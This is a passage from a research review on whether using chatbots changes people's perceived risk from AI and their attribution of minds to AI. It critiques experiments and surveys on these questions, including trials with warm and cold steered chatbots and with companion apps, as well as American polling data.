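Participants in two studies of teaching were more clearly reassured, but the studies had weaker designs. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) reports a pilot in which 20 people took a lesson on writing instructions for a chatbot. Their overall sense of threat from AI fell, including their belief that AI was causing men to lose work (from 4.6 to 3.3 on average), but their answers on whether AI would replace workers in their duties did not change. In *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025), students who had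 feared for their careers said in interviews that they were less afraid after using AI in class. One said that "understanding it has made me fear it less".

We can't determine from either result how much of the change came from using AI. The students also had lessons and a teacher, and probably knew what the teacher hoped they would learn. Some may have become calmer because time had passed. Still, both studies suggest that people might be more reassured when someone helps them make sense of what they see. A researcher could test this by giving the same chatbot to people with and without a lesson.

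### Do the British results conflict with Schmidt's?

The two main experiments appear to disagree. The British participants differed most on the statement "AI poses a serious threat to humanity", which is very abstract and speculative. Schmidt and colleagues found no change in abstract, speculative fears.

The simplest explanation is that Schmidt's experiment was too small. Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding an effect if it exists. With two equal groups of *n* people and the usual 5% significance threshold, the smallest effect a study can detect with that power is about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. An even split of Schmidt's 220 participants would put 110 in each group, making the smallest detectable effect 0.38 standard deviations. With roughly 520 per group, as in the British experiment, it is 0.17.

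On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 0.38 standard deviations is 19 percentage points and 0.17 is about 9. The 10.2-point fall in the British experiment is therefore about 0.2 standard deviations, which that experiment had a good chance of detecting. An experiment with 110 people per group would detect an effect of that size only about a third of the time. Even if Schmidt and colleagues had measured an effect of exactly zero, the difference of 0.2 between the two studies would have a standard error of about 0.15, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

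The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the distinction Schmidt and colleagues draw between concrete and abstract uses of AI. In a simple comparison of two groups of 110, a difference has to be at least 0.26 standard deviations to be significant. Suppose a conversation really reduced every kind of fear by 0.25. Some of the measured effects would be above the threshold by chance and others below it, so use would seem to affect only some fears. To support the distinction, the researchers would have to show that the effect on fears about medicine was significantly larger than the effect on fears about abstract uses. These calculations assume equal groups, and a design that took account of people's earlier opinions could detect smaller differences.

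Sample size may not be the whole explanation, because the participants also did different things. The British participants got help with tedious tasks and could win money for doing them well, whereas Schmidt's had a conversation. If people judge AI by how much it benefits them, the British participants were more likely to be impressed by ChatGPT. Comparing people who did well using ChatGPT with people who did badly wouldn't test this, since those who did well may already have been more skilled or more enthusiastic. A better test would randomly assign people to tasks that the chatbot does well or badly, which neither experiment did.

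The questions differed too. Schmidt and colleagues asked about fear, whereas the British researchers asked whether people agreed that AI is a serious threat. Someone might stop agreeing with that claim without feeling any less uneasy about AI. The British researchers also counted only whether people agreed, so a move from "agree" to a neutral answer would count the same as a move to "strongly disagree". We therefore can't tell from the ten-point fall how many people came to think that AI is safe.

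Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, could also explain the result. People who have just been told to use ChatGPT on tasks it does well could reasonably guess that they are supposed to be impressed. If so, some of the British effect is politeness. But if participants were only being polite, they probably would not also have asked for more government training for workers. They also weren't simply agreeing with everything, since they agreed more with the favourable statements about AI and less with the unfavourable ones.

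Part of the ten-point gap may also come from the British comparison group becoming more worried about AI. In a trial run, the researchers told the comparison group nothing about AI, but many of its members used ChatGPT anyway. In the final version, they told the comparison group not to use it. Doing tedious work by hand while a suitable tool is forbidden might make people see AI as dangerous or improper.

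Some participants may have taken their opinions from ChatGPT. The researchers identified 37 people in the ChatGPT group who had probably used it to write their answer to the open question, and they note that it generally gives very positive answers about AI. Even if all 37 had also asked it whether AI is a threat to humanity and copied a reassuring reply, this would account for less than 4 of the 10 points, because about half of them would otherwise have agreed that AI is a threat.

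None of these problems seems large enough to explain the whole British result. The most plausible reading of the two experiments is that a useful session with a 2023 chatbot reduced people's agreement with broad warnings about AI by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and that Schmidt's experiment was too small to detect this reliably. This conclusion rests mostly on one experiment, and another of similar size could overturn it.

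### Newer models and probabilities

All these experiments used models far weaker than today's. GPT-3.5 often made obvious mistakes, and no participant watched an AI agent carry out a long task. If the participants were reassured partly because they saw what chatbots couldn't do, the results may not hold for people who try a current frontier model. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), a summary of the British study, similarly warns that people may come to see more risk to their own jobs as AI improves and more companies use it.

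No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to use or not use a current frontier model or an agent, and then measured how risky they think AI is. Some recent experiments come close. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), for example, participants reported their trust in AI before and after a conversation with a language model that tried to change their opinions. But everyone had a conversation, and the researchers randomly assigned only whether people received a warning first. Trust is also different from perceived risk.

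*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on the effect of reading about AI. It measured attitudes before and after people read articles about AI, including a set about severe risks to society. A follow-up to the British study is much larger, with 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Haslberger writes in *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* that its aim is to compare the influence of expert forecasts with that of personal encounters with AI. But participants do a task and then watch a video of AI as a coworker or competitor, so they do not use AI themselves.

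We also don't know how long any reassurance lasts. The British and German participants answered within minutes of using the chatbot, before they could discuss it or read the news. The effect could fade within days or build up over months of use. Researchers could find out by questioning the same people again a few weeks later.

The experiments also asked people whether they were afraid or whether they agreed with statements, or asked them to rate how likely something was on a short scale. None asked for the probability of a catastrophe, and changes in agreement are a poor guide to changes in probability. Suppose people call AI a serious threat whenever they put the chance of disaster above 10%, and a tenth of them put it between 10% and 11%. If everyone lowered their estimate by one percentage point, agreement would fall by ten points, as it did in Britain. But if everyone at 60% lowered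 their estimate to 30%, a much larger change, agreement would not fall.

Ordinary people can estimate the probability of at least some AI risks. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that American workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average, whether or not they used it at work. Using AI could still reassure people without this comparison showing it, because people in jobs that AI can do well may be more likely both to use it and to lose their job to it. An experiment that asked for the same probability after people had used a current model would avoid that problem.

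## Experiments on use and the attribution of minds

Contact with a chatbot usually makes people attribute somewhat more of a mind to it. The effect seems to depend on what they see the chatbot do, and using a friendly one for a month can affect what they believe about AI in general. These experiments used newer models than the main experiments on perceived risk, and often lasted longer. But most of them compared different chatbots or surveyed the same people twice, so we know less about what happens when people start using a chatbot for the first time.

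### A few minutes of exposure

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four experiments with LLMs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's responses, and others used a chatbot themselves. One of the researchers summarises the results in *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), a Psychology Today column reprinted by QOSHE. Even a brief demonstration made people rate chatbots higher on agency, and in some cases on experience too. The column gives no figures, so it is evidence of the effect's direction but not its size. The 2026 results agree with the earlier test that Ladak and colleagues describe, in which reading ChatGPT's answers raised ratings of both agency and experience.

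Reading examples sometimes raised the ratings more than using the chatbot did. The researchers think this is because many users asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, and so saw little of the chatbot's humour or creativity. The examples showed a wider range of abilities. This explanation is plausible, but readers and users differed both in what they saw and in whether they took part. An experiment could separate these two effects by showing each reader another participant's conversation with the chatbot. If readers and users still gave different ratings, the difference would be due to taking part.

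If the researchers are right, ordinary use may affect mind attribution less than the striking conversations people post online do. Searching for information is one of the most common uses of chatbots, and someone who asks for a recipe has little reason to think about the chatbot's mind. Hours spent with chatbots would then be a poor guide to how much of a mind people attribute to them.

People with more previous exposure to chatbots also attributed more mind to them, as did people who tend to see human qualities in objects in general. Surveys have found a similar link. In one, according to the University of Waterloo, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. But people who readily see minds in machines may enjoy chatbots more and so use them more, which could explain the link.

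Reading a model's output can also change how people rate human minds. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants rated their own agency and experience before and after seeing LLM responses. Afterwards they rated themselves higher on both, but thought both less unique to humans. People would naturally see these capacities as less unique if they had started to see them, to some degree, in the model. The higher self-ratings are harder to explain. Perhaps people value their own minds more after comparing them with a machine's output, or perhaps they just tend to give higher numbers the second time they answer. If they do tend to give higher numbers, that could also explain some of the rise in ratings of chatbots in before-and-after tests. A group that answered twice without seeing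 any LLM responses would show how much ratings rise from repetition alone.

### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues studied much longer use in their month-long trial. Each participant talked to one of five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The coldest version was formal and avoided any kind of relationship. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, described experiences as if it had lived them and showed a personal interest in the participant.

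The researchers produced these versions with a steering vector, which is a direction in the lists of numbers a language model uses internally to represent text. This one corresponds to relationship-seeking. While the model was writing, they added the vector multiplied by a number from −1 to +1. Positive multipliers made the replies warmer, negative ones made them colder, and zero left the model's behavior unchanged. Written instructions to be friendly would have been less precise, and participants could have overridden them by asking the model to behave differently. In a separate test, 297 people rated how much the model sought a relationship. Their ratings rose steadily with the multiplier, and the model's replies remained coherent.

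The table compares people who talked to a warm version with people who talked to a cold one. Those who talked to the unsteered version are in neither group.

| What participants rated | Warm versions minus cold versions, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| AI actually is conscious | +4.9 |
| The chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
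| The chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

The figure for AI consciousness combines answers to questions about consciousness, emotions, self-awareness, pain and pleasure. The questions were about AI in general, not only the model in the study. At the end, most participants still believed that AI is not truly conscious. A warm manner affected their impressions about twice as much as their beliefs.

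These results compare styles of chatbot, and the researchers asked about consciousness only at the end, so we can't tell whether use itself raises or lowers mind attribution. Suppose people who never use chatbots would rate their belief that AI is conscious at 20 on average. A five-point gap between warm and cold versions would appear if the warm ones raised the rating to 25 and the cold ones had no effect, or if the cold ones lowered it to 15 and the warm ones had no effect.

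The gap is also probably larger than the differences between commercial chatbots. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models became steadily more relationship-seeking over that period, but the median 2025 model corresponded to a multiplier of only 0.28. Few people use a chatbot as cold as the coldest version in the experiment.

Talking about personal and emotional subjects rather than British policy also raised ratings of how conscious AI seems, by 5.4 points, and giving the model a memory of earlier conversations raised them by 4.5. A warm manner had a larger effect than either, and all three apply when someone confides in a warm chatbot that remembers past conversations.

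Liking alone doesn't explain these results. Participants liked moderately warm versions best and reacted against the warmest one, but belief that AI is conscious rose in a roughly straight line with the multiplier. If people attributed consciousness to AI only because they liked the chatbot, that belief should have peaked at the same moderate level. The appeal of the warm versions also faded, from 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation to 4 points more by the twentieth.

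A more likely explanation is that people were swayed somewhat by what the model wrote about itself. The warm versions wrote about emotions and lived experience, which a trusting reader might take as evidence that the model has them. Alternatively, a friendly tone may be enough on its own. An experiment could test this with a model that is just as warm but regularly explains that it has no feelings. If belief in AI consciousness still rose, having chatbots deny sentience would not do much to prevent that belief.

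### One conversation or twenty

In Kirk and colleagues' single-conversation study, 1,506 people answered the final questions a month after talking to the model. Those who had talked to a warm version scored 0.9 points higher than the others on the belief that AI is conscious, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one chatbot to AI systems as a whole.

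The four-point difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported significance levels imply a standard error of at most about 1.5 points for the month-long effect and 1.1 for the single conversation, so the difference is at least 2.2 standard errors. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, however, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

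A bigger problem is that people in the month-long study had talked to the model shortly before they answered, while the others had talked to it a month earlier. A single conversation may have no effect on beliefs about AI consciousness, or it may have an effect that fades within weeks. Jacobs and colleagues found higher ratings right after brief exposure, which makes a temporary effect more credible, although they asked about chatbots rather than AI in general. Asking some people immediately after a single conversation and others a month later would distinguish between these possibilities.

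We don't know how long the effect of a month's use lasts. Participants came to see their chatbot as a friend or a tool within the first week, and their view then stayed about the same, so most of the effect on how conscious they thought it was may also come early. The researchers could not check this because they did not ask about consciousness each week.

Friendly behaviour towards a chatbot does not necessarily mean that people think it has a mind. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and the odds were twice as high as after a single conversation. Yet most of them did not think AI is conscious. People may say goodbye out of habit, or because it would feel odd not to.

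### Companions and the need for company

If people see minds in machines partly because they want company, as one theory holds, this need should affect how they respond to a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano tested this in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), using the companion app Replika. They randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants answered 22 questions about the experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness of the chatbot or games they had been using.

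People who wanted company more on the first day tended to attribute more of a mind to Replika over the three weeks (a correlation of 0.40). Among those who played word games, the correlation was only 0.07. The researchers measured the desire for company before anyone knew which task they would get, so Replika could not have caused that desire. But people who want company may also have some other trait that makes them see minds in chatbots.

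Loneliness did not predict mind attribution (correlation 0.03). The questions about loneliness covered feelings such as being unhappy doing so many things alone, while those about the desire for company covered whether people wanted someone to talk to right now. Guingrich and Graziano point out that chronically lonely people may distrust others and stop looking for contact, so actively wanting company may matter more than lacking it.

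Jacobs found in a doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), that loneliness predicts attributing experience to LLMs, depending on people's previous exposure to them, but does not predict attributing agency. This does not clearly conflict with the Replika result, because Guingrich and Graziano averaged all 22 questions into one score, which could hide a link between loneliness and attributing experience. Jacobs's result also fits the guess that people who need a companion mainly want one that feels something.

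It remains unclear whether using a companion chatbot satisfies the need for company and so weakens the tendency to see a mind in it. The results show no sign that talking to Replika relieved this need. After one and two weeks, Replika users wanted company more than people who played word games (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week), but by day 21 there was no significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness at any point.

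The trial can't show whether using Replika led people to attribute more of a mind to it. Participants did not rate Replika before using it, and the comparison group rated word games instead. (They attributed some mental states even to the games, perhaps because they thought of the game as an opponent.) Asking the word-game players about Replika as well would have allowed a direct comparison between users and non-users.

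### Five days of conversation

Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, came closer to comparing use with non-use. In 2025, 52 people recruited from a university in Singapore spent five days talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five days writing a journal, in random order, for about five minutes a day. The researchers gave everyone the same prompt to make ChatGPT friendly and asked them questions about AI at the end of each period.

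After talking to ChatGPT, people rated AI's empathy at 67.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 51.6 after journaling. This is a large difference, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. However, the questions included whether the system understood the user's intentions, and a person can agree with that without thinking the system feels anything.

AI also seemed slightly more alive to them after the conversations (3.28 against 3.00 on a five-point scale). The rating for human likeness rose almost as much, from 2.98 to 3.20, but that difference was not quite significant. The data hardly support Ho and colleagues' suggestion that people may have come to see chatbots as a separate kind of living entity, without human qualities. The two differences are so similar that chance could easily explain why only one was significant. With a stricter threshold to allow for the nine main outcomes,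 the result for empathy would still be significant, but the result for seeming alive would not.

The true effects may be larger than these figures. More than half the participants talked to ChatGPT for five days before they journaled. If the effect of those conversations lasted through the following week, their answers after journaling would hardly differ from their answers after chatting, and the average difference would be only about half of the real effect.

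General attitudes to AI did not change (3.37 after ChatGPT and 3.40 after journaling), and neither did trust in AI or its perceived intelligence, though people had apparently come to see AI as more understanding. It is not surprising that perceived intelligence stayed the same, because a week of friendly chat shows people little about how well a model can plan or solve problems.

In a larger study, how competent, useful and close an AI seemed depended more on repeated sessions than on the personal information it had about the user. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a language model about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned some people to a model that had no information about them, some to one that had summaries of their earlier conversations, and others to one that had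 a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in.

Closeness differs from mind attribution, so this result doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues' finding that memory makes AI seem more conscious. All 992 people completed every session, so the results leave out anyone who disliked the model enough to stop. Since everyone talked to a model for five days, the study can't show how their opinions would have changed without those conversations.

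### Talking to chatbots and hearing about them

People also form beliefs about chatbots from advertisements, news stories and friends. If a short message can change how people attribute minds to chatbots as much as weeks of conversation can, the differences surveys find between users and non-users may partly reflect what each group has heard about chatbots.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* provides the best evidence. It used three videos about LLMs, each less than five minutes long, with the same introduction, conclusion and explanation of how LLMs learn from data. In the rest of each video, the machine version explained how LLMs generate text, the tool version described what they are good for, and the companion version presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 the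 extent to which LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities.

People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else. Their ratings for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, averaged 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. Their ratings for emotional and related capacities, such as self-awareness, averaged 2.15, compared with 1.62. Ratings for physical capacities, such as feeling tired, did not differ. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were not simply repeating what they had heard. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with 604 people nine months later.

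Each rise of 0.53 points is about 9% of the scale's range. The effect of using a warm chatbot rather than a cold one for a month was 5% of the range for the belief that AI is conscious and 11% for the impression that it is. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but a five-minute video seems to have changed people's answers about as much as the chatbot's warmth did. Participants answered right after the video, and the effect may not have lasted.

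People who watched the machine video, which explained how LLMs work, rated LLMs' mental capacities much the same as people who saw no video. This is evidence against the prediction that knowing how a system works lowers mind attribution, at least when people learn it from a short lesson. Ratings of emotional capacities were already too low to fall much, but ratings of cognitive capacities had room to fall. Perhaps most viewers already knew that LLMs are machines and didn't think this ruled out reasoning or memory.

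Weaker forms of portrayal seem to have little effect. Stone had people read a news story that described LLMs in either human or computational terms, and the wording made no difference to the mental capacities they attributed to LLMs. The companion video presented LLMs as possible companions, whereas Stone changed only the metaphor, which many readers may not have noticed.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* found something similar for opinions about risk. In 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about LLMs or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Half the texts contained phrases such as "how they think", and the other half used phrases about mechanisms and patterns instead. The wording made little or no difference to views on losing control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers, or whether it is good for society.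 The researchers did not ask about mental capacities, so the wording may have led people to attribute more of a mind to AI without changing these opinions.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society and were less confident that testing can make it safe. So a single reading session can change opinions about AI when the content is strong enough. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the readers also became more worried about losing control of AI.

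People also interpret a conversation differently depending on whether they believe they are talking to a human or a chatbot. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which each participant talked to two identical chatbots in random order. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Participants rated Sam as more able to feel and act than D12. This is unsurprising if they believed Sam was human, but it means their ratings depended partly on the label.

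Experience with AI may make people less sensitive to wording. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* compared descriptions that made AI the grammatical agent of an action with descriptions that made it an instrument. The agent wording led people with little experience of AI to hold the AI more responsible, but the trend was the opposite among more experienced people. The study did not assign people's experience, so technical knowledge could be the real cause. If experience is the cause, using chatbots could make people less easily swayed by how others describe AI, even while the conversations make AI seem more like a mind.

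### Do judgements of minds and risk change together?

Someone who comes to see a mind in a chatbot might find AI more threatening, because a thing with its own goals could act against people, or less threatening, because they think the chatbot understands and cares about them.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that made people think of AI as autonomous (able to act without human direction) or as sentient. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four such experiments, giving short written scenarios to 2,702 participants. Sentience raised mind attribution and moral concern for AI more than autonomy did, but raised perceived threat less. Judgements of AI minds and AI risk can therefore change by different amounts, depending on the kind of AI people have in mind.

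Thinking of AI as sentient also made people see it as more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of perceived autonomy on perceived sentience. A person who becomes convinced that a chatbot has feelings may therefore also conclude that it can act on its own, and so find it a little more threatening.

Results for real chatbots and for videos about them also suggest that one judgement can change without the other. The machine video made people feel more positive about LLMs overall than seeing no video did (4.98 compared with 4.48 out of 7), but did not change the mental capacities they attributed to LLMs. Participants in Ho and colleagues' study saw more empathy in AI after a week with ChatGPT but did not rate it as safer or more dangerous. However, the safety scale was poor because it had only three items, which were not very consistent with each other. One of them measured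 whether people felt anxious or relaxed, and a relaxed user could still expect AI to cause a disaster.

In the Replika trial, people who began with more negative views of AI's effects on society attributed less of a mind to the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano found this link in both of their statistical models predicting mind attribution. If people feared AI mainly because they saw a mind in it, we would expect the opposite. People who dislike AI may refuse to engage with a companion or be reluctant to credit it with anything good. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 78 Replika users, so the link may not hold in other groups.

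Fear might also affect how people talk about AI minds. After reading the articles on catastrophic risks, people described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in more human terms. The researchers call this strong evidence, but the data were only 2.7 times as likely if there was a real change as if there was none, which most statisticians would consider weak evidence. The readers may also have picked up phrases from the articles without changing their beliefs.

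None of these studies randomly assigned enough people to use or not use a chatbot and then measured judgements of both AI risk and AI minds well. Schmidt and colleagues included both fear and anthropomorphism, but their experiment was too small to show reliably whether modest changes in one accompany changes in the other. A larger experiment could give some people an AI companion, others an AI agent that does long tasks for them, and a third group neither. If Pauketat and colleagues' results apply to real use, people with the companion should become more likely to believe that AI has feelings, while people who watch an agent work on its own should feel more threatened by AI, even if they think it has no feelings.

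## What surveys of the public show

Surveys can reach people who use chatbots outside experiments, as most users do, including some who have used them for years. But these people chose to start using chatbots, so they may already have differed from non-users, which makes the results harder to interpret.

Surveys suggest that using companion apps is strongly linked to how people judge AI minds, and that using ordinary chatbots is weakly linked, if at all. The evidence on risk is harder to interpret, partly because young Americans use chatbots the most and also expect the most harm from AI.

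### Two surveys about ChatGPT's consciousness

In July 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans how conscious they thought ChatGPT was and how often they used it. According to the University of Waterloo, people who used it more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. In the summer of 2024, Colombatto and colleagues asked another 410 Americans the same question about consciousness and found no significant link between their answers and their chatbot use.

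| | July 2023 | July and August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 | 410 |
| Average rating of ChatGPT's consciousness (1 to 100) | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Share who gave the lowest rating | 33% | 43% |
| Link with use of ChatGPT or similar chatbots | More use, higher ratings | Not significant (0.3 points per step, p = 0.66) |
| Link with use of companion apps | – | More use, higher ratings (4.5 points per step, p < 0.001) |

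The steps in the table are the eight answers people could give in 2024 about how often they used each kind of AI, from never to more than once a day. At 4.5 points per step, people who used companion apps more than once a day would rate ChatGPT about 31 points higher than people who had never used one. The difference between the most frequent chatbot users and people who had never used a chatbot would be only 2 points. Use of voice assistants such as Siri had no link with the ratings.

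A link with chatbot use remains possible. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.0 points per step to a rise of 1.6, so the heaviest users could be as much as 11 points above people who had never used a chatbot, a large difference when the average rating is 21.5. Some of the disagreement between the two surveys could therefore be chance.

Companion apps may also explain some of the difference between the 2023 and 2024 results. In 2024 the researchers estimated the links with all three kinds of AI together, so their figure for chatbots compares people who used companion apps equally often. The 2023 result was about ChatGPT, and people who used it a lot may also have been more likely to use companion apps. If each step up in chatbot use went with 0.3 of a step in companion app use, an analyst who ignored companion apps would find that ratings rose by 0.30 + 0.3 × 4.50, or 1.65 points,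 for each step in chatbot use. That would be statistically significant in a sample of 410, but more than four-fifths of it would come from companion apps.

The users had also changed. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT in July 2023, compared with 34% in early 2025. The early users were curious enough to seek out a new program. By the summer of 2024, at least half of Colombatto's participants used a chatbot once a week or more, many of them presumably because it was useful at work. If people who readily see minds in machines were among the first to try ChatGPT, frequent users would have differed from other people much more in 2023 than a year later, even if using it had never changed anyone's opinion.

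What people did with chatbots may have changed too. Someone new to ChatGPT might ask it whether it has feelings. A year later, the same person may mostly ask it to tidy up spreadsheets, which gives little impression that it has an inner life.

The companion-app explanation is the easiest to check because the 2024 data are public. Anyone could rerun the analysis without companion apps and see whether the link with chatbots reappears. Separating a change in who uses chatbots from a change in how people use them would be harder, because researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly from when they start.

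Colombatto took the 2023 result as a sign of the power of language, since conversation alone can lead people to think that something very unlike them has a mind. Experiments on brief exposure support that idea better than a correlation between use and belief does. In their later paper, Colombatto and colleagues more cautiously suggest that people's beliefs may also depend on their personality and background.

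### Why the ratings fell

The average rating of ChatGPT's consciousness fell by 4 points between the two surveys. Colombatto and colleagues suspect this is because the samples differed. They doubt that chatbot use lowered the ratings, because earlier evidence linked use to higher ratings. But part of that evidence is the 2023 correlation, which their new data did not replicate, and this weakens their argument.

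The procedure had also changed. In 2024, participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and saw advice presented as ChatGPT's. The advice came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned people to do this task before or after rating ChatGPT's mind. Those who did the task first rated ChatGPT's consciousness at 24.2 on average, compared with 18.7 for those who did it afterward. This was in effect a small experiment on exposure, and its result agrees with other experiments in which a brief demonstration raised ratings. But the evidence is weak, because the difference was barely significant and the researchers' Bayesian analysis was inconclusive.

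The 2024 participants who gave their ratings first are the fairest comparison with 2023, and their ratings were about 7 points lower than those of the 2023 participants. If answers varied as much in 2023 as in 2024, that gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups may have differed from the start, or Americans may have become more sceptical as the novelty wore off.

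### Companion apps

Companion app use is strongly linked to belief in AI consciousness, but the apps may not cause that belief. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who wanted company tended to see more of a mind in Replika, and such people are presumably more likely to download companion apps. The apps could also have an effect, since Kirk and colleagues found stronger belief in AI consciousness after a month with a warm chatbot than with a cold one. If so, the effect carries over from one product to another, because the survey participants were rating ChatGPT, not their companion app.

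Careless answers could also create a link between using companion apps and thinking ChatGPT is conscious. Most people rated ChatGPT's consciousness at or near the bottom of the scale, and the median participant had never used a companion app. Anyone who clicked at random would land near the middle of both scales and look like a regular companion user who thinks ChatGPT is fairly conscious.

Reported use of companion apps seems high, which gives some reason to doubt the answers. Average use was 1.68 on a scale from 0 to 7, so at least 24% of participants must have reported having used one. Gottfried and colleagues found that in 2026 only 3% of American adults said they use Character.ai, one of the best-known companion apps, and only 4% said they use any chatbot for companionship. Some of Colombatto's participants may have misunderstood the question or tried an app once out of curiosity. Random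 clicking is unlikely to be the main explanation for the link, because the researchers had already excluded 82 people who failed attention checks. If 30 of the remaining 410 had clicked at random, the resulting link would be about 0.8 points per step, less than a fifth of what the researchers found.

The distinction between chatbots and companion apps has also become less clear. *The Rise of AI Companions*, the Social Science Research Council's summary of a May 2026 Elon University survey, reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Among people who use AI for social and emotional purposes, 31% consider their chatbot a friend and another 15% say the relationship is more complicated than that, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which ran the survey with Elon's polling team.

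Those figures depend heavily on what counts as social use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, far below the 27% figure. Still, a survey that asks only which products people use would now group someone who confides in ChatGPT every night with someone who uses it for tax forms. To learn whether chatbot use affects mind attribution, researchers should ask what people talk about as well as how often.

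Seeing feelings in a chatbot also doesn't seem to make people rely on it more. When advice presented as ChatGPT's contradicted their answer about the two countries, participants in the 2024 survey switched 58% of the time. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, while those who attributed more experience to it switched less often, as did frequent users of companion apps. Yet people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious also said they trusted it more in general. Stated trust is therefore a poor guide to whether people follow a chatbot's advice, at least on questions about population sizes, where a capacity for emotion would not obviously help.

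### A sample with more users

The survey behind *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* is called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience). In late 2024 the team gave its questions to two groups of Americans. One was a nationally representative sample of 1,099, and the other was 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Colombatto's participants in 2024 came from Prolific too. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compare the two groups:

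| | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Work with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Believe sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Average score for mind perception | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Average score for perceived threat | 4.72 | 4.47 |

The Prolific participants were also more educated, more liberal and less religious, so the gap between the samples doesn't show that using AI makes people calmer about it or less ready to see a mind in it. The researchers therefore estimated how people's answers varied with each characteristic, and how much of the gap each one could explain.

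People with more experience of AI tended to see more threat in it, although the table suggests the opposite. The Prolific participants had more experience than the national sample, which should have put them about 0.15 points above it on perceived threat, but for other reasons they were 0.25 points below it. Experience had almost no link with how much of a mind people saw in AI. People who read and watched more about AI tended to see more of a mind in it and less of a threat.

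This is only a hint about chatbots, because the questions about experience covered not just talking to an AI but also seeing someone abuse a robot and discussing AI with friends. The characteristics the researchers measured explained less than half of the gap between the samples, and the researchers give no margins of error for these estimates. They conclude that adjusting for such characteristics would not easily turn Prolific results into national ones. The levels in Colombatto's 2024 survey may well therefore understate how conscious Americans in general think ChatGPT is.

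### Do the young use AI more and worry more?

In one of the most direct surveys available, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 whether they use chatbots and what effect they think AI will have on society over the next 20 years.

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66% | 48% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 61% | 39% |
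| Aged 50 to 64 | 42% | 38% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% |
| Men | 50% | 36% |
| Women | 47% | 43% |
| White | 46% | 43% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 70% | 24% |

Part of the age difference arises because older people were more likely to say they didn't know what effect AI would have (21% of the oldest group, compared with 8% of the youngest). Among those who did have a view, 52% of the youngest and 44% of the oldest expected a negative effect, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. The age groups hardly differed on whether AI is advancing too quickly, with 61% to 65% of each agreeing that it is.

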